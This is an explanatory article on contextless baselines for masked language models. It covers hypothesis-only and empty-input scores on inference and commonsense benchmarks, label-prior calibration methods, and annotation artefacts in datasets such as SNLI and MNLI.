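# Contextless baselines: how well masked language models do on inference and commonsense tasks with the context removed

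## The tasks, the models and what it means to remove the context

A contextless baseline is the score a language model gets on a test after researchers have removed the part of each item that the model should reason from. If the item is a story with four possible endings, they remove the story and keep the endings. If the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, they remove the first sentence. The items should then be unanswerable, and the model should score no better than chance. On several well-known tests, models still score well above chance, which raises the question of how well ordinary scores on those tests measure reasoning from context. Much of the work on this question used masked language models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, on tests of inference and common sense.

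### How a masked language model works

A masked language model learns by filling in missing words. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), picked 15% of the positions at random and trained a network to predict the original token at each one. They replaced the token with a mask marker at 80% of those positions, replaced it with a random token at 10%, and left it unchanged at the other 10%. They didn't always use the marker because it does not appear when people later adapt the model to a task. They trained the model on a collection of books and English Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion words.

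A masked language model predicts a missing token from the words on both sides of it, whereas a left-to-right model, the type behind today's chatbots, predicts each token only from the tokens before it.

BERT also learned to tell whether one segment of text followed another in the source document. RoBERTa, its 2019 successor, kept the architecture but dropped this task, and trained for longer on roughly ten times the data, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026).

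These models are small by current standards (the larger BERT has 340 million parameters), but people still use them heavily. In *ModernELECTRA*, Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) call two-way encoders "the workhorse of production NLP" and say they are used to classify text, pick out names, re-rank search results, and produce the numerical representations that retrieval systems search over. Some of these encoders are not masked language models in the strict sense. DeBERTaV3, a popular one, was trained to spot tokens that a smaller network had swapped in.

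### Getting an answer out of the model

A pretrained BERT gives probabilities for words, but a test requires a label or a choice, so the model is usually fine-tuned with an added classification layer. Devlin and colleagues put a special marker at the start of every input and used the network's final vector at that position, C, as a summary of the whole input. The new layer's weights W, which start out random, turn C into label probabilities, softmax(CWᵀ), and training on labelled examples adjusts them together with all the old weights. *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (2020) counts 2,048 new parameters for a two-label task with RoBERTa-large, which is a lot to learn from a few dozen examples. On a multiple-choice test, the model normally runs once per option, the layer gives each option a single score, and the option with the highest score is the model's answer.

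The alternative is to have the model fill in a blank. *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (2020) describes a method in which a pattern turns each item into a sentence with one blank, and a fixed list pairs each label with a word, such as "yes" or "no". The predicted label is the one whose word the model gives the highest probability in the blank. This method needs no training on the task, but researchers often add a little, so some blank-filling results come from models that have been trained on the task.

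For multiple-choice items there is also scoring, where the model rates each candidate text and the best-rated one is its answer. A left-to-right model can do this directly by multiplying its predictions along the sentence. A masked model cannot, so Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, hide each token in turn and add up the log probabilities:

PLL(W) = Σₜ log P(wₜ | all the other tokens of W)

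The sum is called the pseudo-log-likelihood. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, divided a score of this kind by the number of words, to reduce the effect of sentence length, and used it on seven commonsense tests. On the video-caption part of HellaSwag, where the model picks one of four continuations, RoBERTa-large was right 50% of the time with no training on the task, compared with 25% for guessing. That result may reflect common sense, but the score alone doesn't show how much of the accuracy the model could have reached from the continuations alone.

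### The two kinds of test

Natural language inference is the task of deciding how a sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The label is entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes it false, and neutral if it settles nothing. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,152 such pairs, the SNLI corpus, by showing crowd workers a photo caption without the photo. The workers wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The instructions gave "Two dogs are running through a field" as a sample premise, with these hypotheses:

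- "There are animals outdoors" (entailment)
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral)
- "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction)

The couch sentence is a contradiction only because both captions describe the same photo. A later corpus, MNLI, has the same format and 433,000 pairs from ten kinds of speech and writing.

Multiple-choice commonsense tests present a situation and a set of options, and the correct answer is the option that fits best. The Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA) is a small, widely used example. Gordon's *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)* reports that it has 1,000 questions, half for development and half for testing. Each has an opening sentence and two possible causes or effects. *Improving Commonsense Causal Reasoning* (2021) reproduces an item that begins "The bananas ripened". The two possible effects are "We squeezed them" and "We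 ate them", and the second is correct.

The context is whatever the answer should follow from: the premise in an inference pair, and the story or question in a multiple-choice item. The usage comes from Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, who gave the name "contextless" to cues that sit in the hypothesis or the options alone. (COPA's designers also used the word "premise" for their opening sentence. It is context either way.)

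The context and the answer are not always easy to separate. In WinoGrande, a test where the model fills a gap with one of two nouns, the options are single words or names, which leave little to score on their own. In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021) give the example of an item that ends "I got lost when the GPS got turned off". They cut everything before the candidate noun and scored "GPS got turned off", so what they call the answer-only condition still includes part of the original sentence.

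### Taking the context away

Here are the dogs and the bananas under each treatment.

| Treatment | Inference item | Multiple-choice item |
|---|---|---|
| Full input | Two dogs are running through a field. / There are animals outdoors. | The bananas ripened. What was the effect? / We squeezed them. / We ate them. |
| Context deleted | There are animals outdoors. | We squeezed them. / We ate them. |
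| Context replaced with filler | Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet. / There are animals outdoors. | Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet. / We squeezed them. / We ate them. |
| Context scrambled | Field a running two through dogs are. / There are animals outdoors. | Bananas ripened the. What was the effect? / We squeezed them. / We ate them. |
| Nothing specific to the item | (blank) / (blank) | Which is more plausible? (a) (blank) (b) (blank) |

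Deletion is the simplest treatment, and it gives the hypothesis-only baseline in one column and the answer-only baseline in the other. It also changes the shape of the input, because a model trained on thousands of sentence pairs now gets a single sentence. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, describe a further problem for left-to-right models. These models give very low probabilities to the opening tokens of any text, and later tokens become easier to predict as the text before them grows. When the story is deleted, each ending loses the text that would have made it easier to predict. Chizhov and colleagues therefore ran HellaSwag once with the context deleted and once with a few sentences of "Lorem ipsum" in its place. Filler keeps some text in front of the ending, but mock Latin followed by English is also an odd input, so it makes sense to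 run both versions and see whether the results agree.

Scrambling is a much weaker treatment because every word is still there. A reader who sees "dogs" and "field" in any order can guess that there are animals outdoors. A high score after scrambling is evidence that the test can be solved without word order, but not that it can be solved without the premise. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020) groups all these methods as "partial baselines" and reports a case where models came close to the best scores of the time on SNLI and MNLI with the words of both sentences shuffled. That result is about word order, so it should not go in the same column as a hypothesis-only score.

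The bottom row of the table also removes the hypothesis or the options. No answer to such an input is right or wrong, so items can't be graded individually. The output shows only the model's label prior, which is its tendency to predict some labels over others when given no item text. In the multiple-choice column, this prior can be measured only if the model answers with a letter, because a model that scores the text of each option would give two blanks the same score.

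### Training on the reduced input, or only testing on it

Two experiments can feed a model exactly the same stripped-down test items and still measure different things, because the training differed.

If researchers also train the model on stripped-down items, they are testing the dataset. When a classifier trained only on hypotheses beats chance on new ones, the hypotheses must contain cues that correlate with the labels. This does not show whether a model given both sentences would use them. Schlegel and colleagues also warn that a near-chance score does not prove the data is clean. In MNLI, for example, a hypothesis that shares many words with its premise tends to be labelled entailment, and a hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect that overlap.

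If a model was trained on full items, or not trained on the task at all, and the context is removed only at test time, the result shows only how that model handles a partial item. A low score is then hard to interpret, because the remaining text may lack cues to the answer or the input may be unlike anything in the model's training.

In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) compared removing words only at test time with removing them in training too. They deleted whole classes of words from both sentences of each MNLI pair, rather than removing the premise. Without its nouns, the dogs item would read "Two are running through a" and "There are outdoors". BERT scored 83.7% on the intact data. It scored 69.8% when nouns were missing from the test items only, and 73.4% when they were missing from the training items too. When only nouns and verbs were left, the gap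 was wider, with scores of 52.9% and 61.3%. The test items in each comparison were identical, so those 8 points come from signal in the remaining words that the normally trained BERT did not use. A test-time score can therefore understate how well the remaining words predict the labels.

### How far above chance is far enough

Uniform chance is one divided by the number of labels or options, which is 50% for COPA, 33.3% for three-way inference and 25% for HellaSwag. It is a suitable baseline only when the correct answers are spread evenly. When they aren't, the better comparison is the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier on hypotheses alone for ten datasets. On Add-one RTE, which has two labels, the classifier scored 85.27%, well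 above chance but exactly equal to the majority baseline, because it gave every test item the most common label.

The labels in SNLI are nearly even, and the majority baseline on the test set is 34.28%. On the multiple-choice tests, the majority baseline is mostly the same as random guessing. Gordon's COPA puts the correct alternative in a random position, and Hoffmann and colleagues found on their four tests that always choosing the most common label, or the longest answer, did about as well as picking at random.

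A model that guesses on n items, with probability p of being right on each, will usually score above or below p by luck. The typical size of this difference, the standard error, is √(p(1−p)/n). WinoGrande's public validation set has 1,267 two-option items, and *WinoWhat* (2025) confirms that its labels are balanced, so the standard error at 50% is √(0.25/1267), or 1.4 percentage points. The table gives the same calculation for other tests. Its last column is the score that a guesser would exceed only about one time in forty.

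| Test | Items | Uniform chance | Standard error (points) | Upper limit for plain luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (test half) | 500 | 50% | 2.2 | 54.4% |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 50% | 1.4 | 52.8% |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 50% | 1.2 | 52.3% |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 33.3% | 1.1 | 35.4% |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 25% | 0.4 | 25.8% |

Hoffmann and colleagues report an answer-only score of 52.4% on WinoGrande for a left-to-right model with 7 billion parameters. That is 1.7 standard errors above chance, and random guessing would score at least as high a little under 5% of the time. The result is weak evidence on its own, and weaker still beside the other five models in the same series, which scored between 48.5% and 50.8%. The largest, with 280 billion parameters, scored 50.8%. If six models guessed at random independently, at least one would reach 52.4% about a quarter of the time. On HellaSwag, a score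 2.4 points above chance would be more than five standard errors above it.

The formula accounts only for chance in which items are in the test. Fine-tuning adds more randomness, because the new layer starts from random weights and the training examples arrive in random order. Devlin and colleagues found that the larger BERT was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they restarted fine-tuning several times and kept the run that did best on the development set. The "±" after a fine-tuned score usually gives the spread between such runs, which can be small even when the test has too few items to support a conclusion.

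### Where an above-chance score could come from

A score well above the majority baseline could come from an annotation artefact, a pattern left in the dataset by the way it was made. If workers who need a false caption often write about people asleep or pets on couches, then "The pets are sitting on a couch" suggests contradiction whatever the photo showed. The score could also come from the label prior, if the model happens to favour the answers that are more common in the test. When the labels are perfectly balanced, a model that always gives the same label gains nothing from this preference.

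A model may also answer correctly without the context because it has background knowledge. One of the hypotheses in the datasets that Poliak and colleagues studied is "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes", which is true under any premise. They allow that using such knowledge may be a legitimate part of understanding language, even if it goes against the spirit of an inference test, but they are more critical of relying on "learned statistical irregularities". It can be hard to tell which of the two a model has used on a given item. A model that picks "We ate them" when the mention of bananas has been removed is marked correct whether it has learned that people eat things more often than they squeeze them or only that the phrase is more common in its training text.

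## Empty inputs and the labels a model favours in advance

To have RoBERTa do inference by filling in a blank, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, put the blank between the two sentences, so the dogs item would read "Two dogs are running through a field? ___, there are animals outdoors." Suppose "yes" stands for entailment, "maybe" for neutral and "no" for contradiction. RoBERTa scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the blank, but only the scores of the three label words count. A softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

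P(label | item) = exp(score of its label word) / Σ exp(score of each label word)

According to *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, the advantage of using words as labels is that the model chooses between words it already knows instead of labels "without inherent meaning". The drawback is that some words are much more common than others in the model's training text, and some fit a given blank better regardless of what the surrounding sentences are about.

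To measure which labels a model favours in advance, researchers replace both sentences in the template with "N/A", which gives "N/A? ___, N/A." They may also use an empty string or random words. A model with no preference would give each of the three label words a probability of one third.

### What models predict for an empty prompt

The probabilities are usually far from equal. In an example from *Unleashing the Multilingual Encoder Potential* (2023), a multilingual masked model given only the mask marker assigns 92% to "good" when the options are "good" and "bad". In *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024), BERT-base fills in the religion of a person whose name is missing and assigns about 90% to "Christian".

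The best measurements for RoBERTa come from *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models* (He, Long and Roy, 2024). They had GPT-4 write a thousand meaningless inputs, such as "This is an example sentence." and "A message without purpose.", and averaged RoBERTa's label probabilities over them. They report the variance across labels, which is zero when all labels are equally probable. On Subj, a test with the labels "subjective" and "objective", the variance was 0.195, which means that one label got at least 81% of the probability. On SST-5, which grades film reviews on a five-point scale, the variance was only 0.011, so the strength of the model's prior can vary widely between tests.

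A prior of this kind also affects predictions on real items. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) gave masked models factual prompts such as "___ was born in ___", with and without the person's name. In more than half of the relations, the two sets of predictions had a correlation above 0.6. The paper concludes that the template "dominates" those predictions, but that word is strong for relations near the threshold, because a correlation of 0.6 accounts for only about a third of the variation.

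Part of a model's bias towards certain labels comes from the label words. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-3, a left-to-right model, on a set of articles spread evenly over 14 topics. GPT-3 predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist", and across all the topics it tended to predict label words more often when they were more common on the web (a correlation of 0.67). The rest of the prompt also affects which label the model favours. When Zhao and colleagues put four solved examples before each film review, three positive and then one negative, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of the reviews negative.

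The vocabulary of the dataset can also shift the prior. Fei and colleagues prompted GPT-J, another left-to-right model, to label random English words as hateful or neutral, and it favoured neither label. When they drew the random words from a collection of tweets, about half of them hateful, it assigned 95% probability to "hate". They call this domain-label bias and measure it as half the summed absolute difference between the two sets of label probabilities, so it runs from 0 to 1. Inference datasets had the least of this bias among the task types they compared.

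### Why the score is one label's share of the test

If removing the context leaves nothing specific to the item, the input is the same string for every test item. The model therefore returns the same probabilities each time and always predicts the same label. Its accuracy is the share of test items with that label.

A model that gives every item the same label scores 33.3% on a three-label test with equal numbers of each label, whichever label it favours. SNLI's labels are close to balanced, but in SICK, another three-label inference set, the most common label covers 56.9% of the items. A model that favours that label scores 56.9% without seeing any of the text, 23.6 points above uniform chance. This score reflects the imbalance in the labels and does not measure inference. The other two labels share the remaining 43.1%, so a model that favours the rarer of them scores below 22%.

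Accuracy is also a poor measure of how strong the prior is, and the label probabilities are a better one. Accuracy counts only the top label, so probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 give the same score as 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

### When an empty-input score can move

The argument assumes that the filler is the same for every item. If researchers draw new random words each time, the top label may change from item to item. As long as the filler has no connection with the item it replaces, the expected accuracy is

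Σ (how often the model predicts the label) × (that label's share of the test)

Suppose a model gives the most common label on SICK for 70% of the random fillers and each of the other two labels for 15%. Its expected accuracy is 0.70 × 56.9 + 0.15 × 43.1, or 46.3%. This is a weighted average of the label shares, so measured accuracy can exceed the largest share only by luck. On a balanced test with three labels, the expected accuracy is 33.3%.

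Filler can also carry information by accident. If neutral hypotheses in some dataset tend to be long, and researchers match the length of the filler to the sentence it replaces, the length gives the label away. The same problem arises when a prompt includes solved examples and researchers choose them by their similarity to the test item. (Mock Latin in place of a story, with the real answer options after it, is not an empty input at all, since the options may contain cues.)

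Another exception comes from trying many prompts and keeping the best. On an unbalanced test, different templates may favour different labels, and the highest-scoring template will be one that favours the most common label. Its empty-input score then equals the majority baseline. On a balanced test, searching over prompts can't raise the score if the filler is constant, but it can if the filler is random, because each prompt produces a new set of guesses. On 500 balanced three-label items, a guessing model's accuracy has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, and the best of 20 independent prompts would on average reach about 37%.

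Such searches are common because the choice of template strongly affects results on real inputs. In *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) tested a Chinese RoBERTa on a balanced set of product reviews, with no training on the task. It scored 73.1% when the blank came before "pleased", 55.7% when "good" replaced "pleased", and 50.5% with an irrelevant template about colours. They note that most earlier work picks the template by its score on labelled examples, even when it presents the result as needing no labelled data.

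### Dividing by the empty-input probabilities

If the prior can be measured, it can also be taken out. Zhao and colleagues did this with a method they call contextual calibration. They ran the prompt once with content-free filler and divided each label's probability on a real item by its probability on the filler:

corrected score(label) = P(label | item) / P(label | filler)

The label with the highest corrected score is the new answer. In the invented inference item below, the last row gives the ratios rescaled to add up to 1.

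| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Real item | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Ratio | 0.83 | 1.50 | 1.17 |
| Corrected | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.33 |

The uncorrected answer is entailment. But the model gave entailment an even higher probability when the input was empty, while the real sentences raised the probability of neutral by half, so the corrected answer is neutral.

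With two labels, calibration simply moves the cut-off. In one of Zhao and colleagues' sentiment prompts, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive. After calibration, a review on that prompt counts as positive only if its original probability is above 61.8% rather than 50%. The order of the reviews, from most to least positive, stays the same. Calibration also gives all the labels equal probability on the empty input by construction, so an empty-input baseline for a calibrated model is uninformative.

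The gains on inference were uneven. With no solved examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 rose from 30.4% to 48.2% on CB, a small three-label dataset, but stayed at 57.8% on RTE, which has two labels. With eight examples, it rose from 59.6% to 65.0% on CB and fell slightly on RTE, from 66.2% to 65.5%.

*Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023) reports a larger effect. It tested FlanT5, a model that reads the whole input and then generates an answer, on inference with six prompts and 64 sets of label words. Average accuracy on full SNLI items was 45.2%. Dividing the label words' probabilities by their probabilities for an empty string raised it to 75.2%, and the same step raised accuracy on MNLI from 43.5% to 66.1%. The words for entailment and contradiction had often been too probable, so the model answered neutral too rarely. FlanT5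 had been trained on similar tasks, so it probably already had the ability, and the choice of label words was hiding it. A raw full-input score can therefore understate what a model gets from the context, and the error would carry over into a context gain calculated by subtracting a contextless baseline from that score.

### Random words from the dataset

"N/A" contains none of the test's vocabulary, so dividing by the label probabilities it produces cannot remove a preference like GPT-J's for "hate". Fei and colleagues instead propose domain-context calibration. They pool the words of all the unlabelled test items, randomly draw as many words as an average item contains, and put them in the prompt as the input. They repeat this 20 times, average the label probabilities and divide by the average, as in contextual calibration. The random texts keep the dataset's vocabulary but mix words from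 items with different labels. About 50 unlabelled texts were enough for a stable estimate.

With no training on the tasks, RoBERTa-large had a mean macro-F1 over 24 datasets of 37.5 without calibration, 38.1 with contextual calibration and 48.8 with domain-context calibration. Macro-F1 is the average of a score for each label, based on the model's misses and false alarms, so rare labels count as much as common ones. Contextual calibration lowered the score on 13 of the 24 datasets, while domain-context calibration lowered it on none.

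The biggest gains were on tests that ask whether a text is hateful, offensive or ironic. On the test for hateful tweets, RoBERTa's macro-F1 rose from 32.9 to 59.0. Giving every item the same answer on an evenly split two-label test yields a macro-F1 of 33.3, so even with the full text of each tweet, RoBERTa originally scored about what it could have scored with a constant answer.

On the four inference datasets, the picture is less clear:

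| Dataset | No calibration | Contextual | Domain-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 39.2 | 46.0 | 44.6 |
| CB | 21.3 | 34.9 | 27.5 |
| WNLI | 32.9 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| SICK | 38.2 | 39.7 | 54.2 |

Contextual calibration did better than domain-context calibration on RTE and CB, and scores on WNLI hardly changed. Without SICK, domain-context calibration would have the lower average. This fits the finding that inference datasets have little domain-label bias, so calibrating with random in-domain words has less to correct.

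Choosing label words unrelated to the topic is another way to avoid the problem. When Fei and colleagues replaced "neutral" and "hate" with the letters X and Y, GPT-J's preference no longer depended on the vocabulary of the tweets. But GPT-J still scored best with the original words after domain-context calibration, presumably because "hate" also indicates what the task is.

### Is meaningless text neutral?

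These methods treat the model's output on filler as its prior, which is wrong when the filler itself favours a label, as it often does. Fei and colleagues found that calibrating GPT-J with "N/A" tilted it towards positive answers on sentiment tests, and that a longer string of "N/A" tilted it further. Random English words did not have this effect. Zhao and colleagues compared fillers for GPT-3 on film reviews. Accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% after calibrating with "the" and 79.4% with "the man.", although both fillers seem empty. In their main experiments they averaged over "N/A", a mask marker and the empty string.

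Inference tasks pose an additional problem because they have two slots to fill. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, point out that if both slots contain "N/A", the texts are identical, and any text entails itself. A model that answers "entailment" may therefore be right. Similarly, "neutral" could arguably be the right answer when the slots contain two unrelated strings of nonsense. In their tests with PaLM 2-S, a left-to-right model, contextual calibration cut accuracy from 68.5% to 60.1% on MNLI and from 81.2% to 56.9% on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question. Calibrating with random in-domain words also lowered accuracy, but by less.

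Their explanation is a hypothesis, and it doesn't fit everything they report. Dividing by an inflated entailment probability should push answers away from entailment, yet they describe the calibrated predictions on QNLI as leaning towards it. The larger PaLM 2-L also gained from contextual calibration on both tests. The results do show that a correction based on filler can lower an inference score.

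Zhou and colleagues therefore replaced the filler with a batch of real, unlabelled test items. They averaged each label's probability over the batch and used that average to correct the model's predictions. This raised PaLM 2-S's accuracy to 75.1% on MNLI and 82.5% on QNLI, and about ten items were enough. *Knowledgeable Prompt-tuning* (2021) had already applied the same idea to masked models, averaging the probabilities predicted at the blank.

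*Beyond Prompting* (2022) objects that this works only because the usual test sets happen to be balanced. An average over real items mixes the model's prior with the true share of each label. A perfect model would give SICK's most common label to 56.9% of the items, and the correction would treat that as a bias and lower the label's probability, which could make correct predictions on borderline items wrong. Liusie and colleagues' version avoids this when the true shares are known, because it adjusts the probabilities until their average matches any chosen set of shares. With equal shares as the target, it reached 78.5% on SNLI, less than a percentage point below the best result any reweighting could achieve using the true labels.

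### Retraining on null inputs

Calibration leaves the model as it is and corrects the output. He, Long and Roy instead changed RoBERTa itself, so that it would give equal probabilities when the input has no content. From GPT-4's thousand meaningless inputs they kept the 800 that, by BERT's estimate, the answer template could most plausibly follow. This removed most of the random strings of symbols. They then trained on these inputs with a loss that grows as the label probabilities P move away from the uniform distribution U. For K labels, the distance is

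D(U‖P) = Σ (1/K) · log((1/K) / P(label))

This distance is zero when all the labels are equally probable and 0.24 for the invented filler probabilities of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30. The loss is the average distance for single inputs plus the distance for the whole batch. Training changed only the offsets that each layer adds to its output, which make up about 0.1% of the model's parameters. RoBERTa predicted masked words in ordinary text about as well after training as before.

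On eight sentiment and topic datasets, with no labelled examples, retraining the model raised the average score from 44.3 to 54.0, while dividing its outputs by a filler-based estimate raised it to 51.1. With 16 examples per label for fine-tuning, retraining the model before fine-tuning raised the average from 77.1 to 79.3, but dividing the fine-tuned model's outputs lowered it to 74.8.

Inference was harder. Without fine-tuning, RoBERTa-large scored at chance level even with both sentences in view, with 32.7% on MNLI and 33.6% on SNLI. With this prompt, there was therefore no above-chance accuracy that a contextless cue could explain. Retraining raised the scores to 37.7% and 36.7%. After fine-tuning on 16 examples per label, the gains were about one point, smaller than the spread between runs. He and colleagues attributed the weak results partly to RoBERTa's limits and partly to their filler,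 which was one sentence, whereas the task uses two.

The method can also overcorrect, because a model that has learned to give equal probabilities to meaningless text may start to do so for all text. Accuracy typically rose during the first batch or first few batches, then fell and became unstable. For use without labelled data, the researchers therefore stop after one batch of 32 inputs. They chose this rule by tracking accuracy on the full test sets, so the gains "without labelled examples" depend partly on labels.

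### Option letters and positions

In a multiple-choice test where the model answers with a letter, the letters are the label words and can have priors too. A model may favour "A" as a token, or whichever option comes first or last. With the options blanked out, it gives the same letter every time, so its accuracy equals that letter's share of the answer key. On COPA, this is about 50%. On a test where "C" is correct more often than the other letters, a model that favours "C" gains an advantage that could be mistaken for the effect of a cue in the options.

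Zhou and colleagues cite Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), who found position preferences in multiple-choice questions, and Zheng and colleagues (2023), who estimate the prior by reordering the options. The simplest form of reordering is to run each item in every order and average the probabilities by option instead of by letter. Suppose the bananas item lists "We squeezed them" as A and "We ate them" as B, and a model gives A 70%. With the options swapped, it gives A 80%. The model chooses A both times, but the correct option, "We ate them", gets 30% and then 80%. Its average of 55% is the higher of the two, because averaging cancels out the preference for A.

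Changing an option's letter and position together doesn't show which of the two a model favours. Researchers can separate them by keeping the options in place and exchanging only the letters. Neither preference arises in the usual fine-tuned BERT or RoBERTa, which processes one option at a time, without letters. Dividing an option's score by the probability of its text alone corrects for the option's wording, but not for its letter or position.

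## Classifiers trained on the hypothesis alone

An empty input shows only a model's label prior. If researchers remove the premise but keep the hypothesis, the input varies from item to item, and they can measure how well the hypothesis alone predicts the label.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the procedure in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. Researchers choose which part of the input to keep, reduce every training and test item to that part without changing the labels, train a new model on the reduced training set, and test it on the reduced test set. The resulting accuracy is the hypothesis-only baseline, which should be compared with the majority baseline.

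*Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models* (2021) tested models trained on full premise-hypothesis pairs, removing the premises only from the test items. BERT and RoBERTa lost much more accuracy than two older models, and the paper concludes that BERT and RoBERTa are more robust against artefacts. But they could also have lost accuracy because they weren't trained on hypotheses alone.

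### The first results, and what masked models added

In 2018, several groups independently found that classifiers trained on the hypothesis alone beat the majority baseline. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, where the majority baseline is 34.3%. On MNLI, it scored 53.9% on the "matched" test set, which has the same kinds of text as the training data, and 52.3% on the "mismatched" set, which has other kinds. The majority baselines for both sets are about 35%. Poliak and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which reads the sentence word by word, and got 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on both MNLI sets.

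Masked models do only slightly better on SNLI. Feng and colleagues' BERT classifier scored 70.1% on hypotheses alone and 88.3% on full pairs, a context gain of 18 points. Adding the premise's last noun to the hypothesis raised the first score to 74.6%. Kavumba and colleagues got 71.9% with RoBERTa on hypotheses alone. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, got 71.8%, against 92.6% with the full input, and *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) reports 70% against 91%. FastText can't represent word order beyond adjacent pairs and had none of BERT's pretraining, yet it came within five points of all these hypothesis-only scores. Most of the information about the label in an SNLI hypothesis must therefore be in single words and short phrases.

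It's tempting to read 71.9% as the share of hypotheses that contain a cue, and Kavumba and colleagues do describe it that way. But a classifier also gets some items right by luck. Suppose a cue settles the label for a share c of the items, and the classifier guesses on the rest, with a one-in-three chance of being right:

accuracy = c + (1 − c)/3

An accuracy of 71.9% then corresponds to c = 58%, and fastText's 67.0% to about 51%. The model is rough because most cues only make a label more likely, but it shows how far accuracy can overstate the share of items with cues.

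### How the workers gave the labels away

The crowd workers who wrote SNLI had to produce three sentences for every caption, one per label. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that they found quick ways of doing it. One caption in the corpus describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The worker wrote:

- "There are at least three people on a loading dock." (entailment)
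- "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." (neutral)
- "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." (contradiction)

A worker can write a sentence that is certainly true by being vaguer than the caption, for example by replacing "dogs" with "animals", "guitar" with "instrument", or an exact number with "some" or "at least". A worker can write one that might be true by adding a detail the caption leaves open, such as a purpose, a cause or an adjective like "tall" or "sad". The easiest way to write a false sentence is to negate something.

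Another way to write a contradiction is to describe something that can't happen during the scene in the photo. The captions mostly describe people doing things, so "sleeping" contradicts nearly all of them. Gururangan and colleagues think "cat" became a sign of contradiction because so many photos show dogs.

Hypothesis length is also a cue to the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral.

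The instructions may have strengthened these patterns. The dogs example comes from the guidelines that every SNLI worker read, and its three answers contain a general noun with "outdoors", a purpose clause ("to catch a stick") and an incompatible activity ("sitting on a couch"). Gururangan and colleagues suggest that it primed the workers to write similar hypotheses. The corpus alone can't confirm this, because nobody collected a version with a different example.

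### Give-away words

For single words, Poliak and colleagues measured the effect as the share of a word's occurrences that come with a given label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

In their SNLI list, "sleeping" occurs 108 times and has a score of 0.88 for contradiction, so about 95 of those occurrences are in contradictions. A classifier that always answers "contradiction" when it sees this word gets those 95 right, while random guessing would get about 36. "Nobody" has a score of 1.00 but occurs only 52 times, so the same rule gets all 52 right, while guessing would get about 17. "Sleeping" therefore adds more correct answers than "nobody" (about 59 compared with 35), even though it is less reliable.

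A word that occurs only once always has a score of 1 for some label, so Poliak and colleagues listed only words with at least five occurrences. Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of p(label | word) / p(label), and added 100 to the raw counts so that rare words could not top the list by chance. For "sleeping", the unsmoothed ratio is 0.88 / 0.33, so contradiction is about 2.6 times as likely when the hypothesis contains the word as it is overall.

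Longer patterns are often stronger signals of the label. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) searched the training sets for patterns of up to three words, allowing gaps between them. In SNLI, 97.5% of hypotheses that match "dog … sleeping" are contradictions, as are 85.2% of those with "video games", while 96.4% of those with "in this picture" are entailments. A classifier given only such patterns scored 64.4% on SNLI and 52.9% on MNLI, close to fastText's scores.

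The cues in MNLI are weaker, which fits its lower hypothesis-only scores. Sentences that start with "Nobody" are contradictions 99.7% of the time in SNLI but 77.1% in MNLI. Among frequent words in MNLI, the strongest cue for entailment is "Several", at only 54.7%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) examined two-word phrases in SNLI and found the same three patterns: "nobody is" for contradiction, "a human" for entailment, and phrases about intentions, such as "going to", for neutral.

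A word that usually indicates one label can also appear in an example with a different label. One SNLI premise describes a bare-chested man fitting his head and arm into a toilet seat. Its hypothesis begins "A gentleman with no chest hair" and is labeled entailment, although "no" usually indicates contradiction. Such examples are useful for testing whether a model given both sentences still relies on that word.

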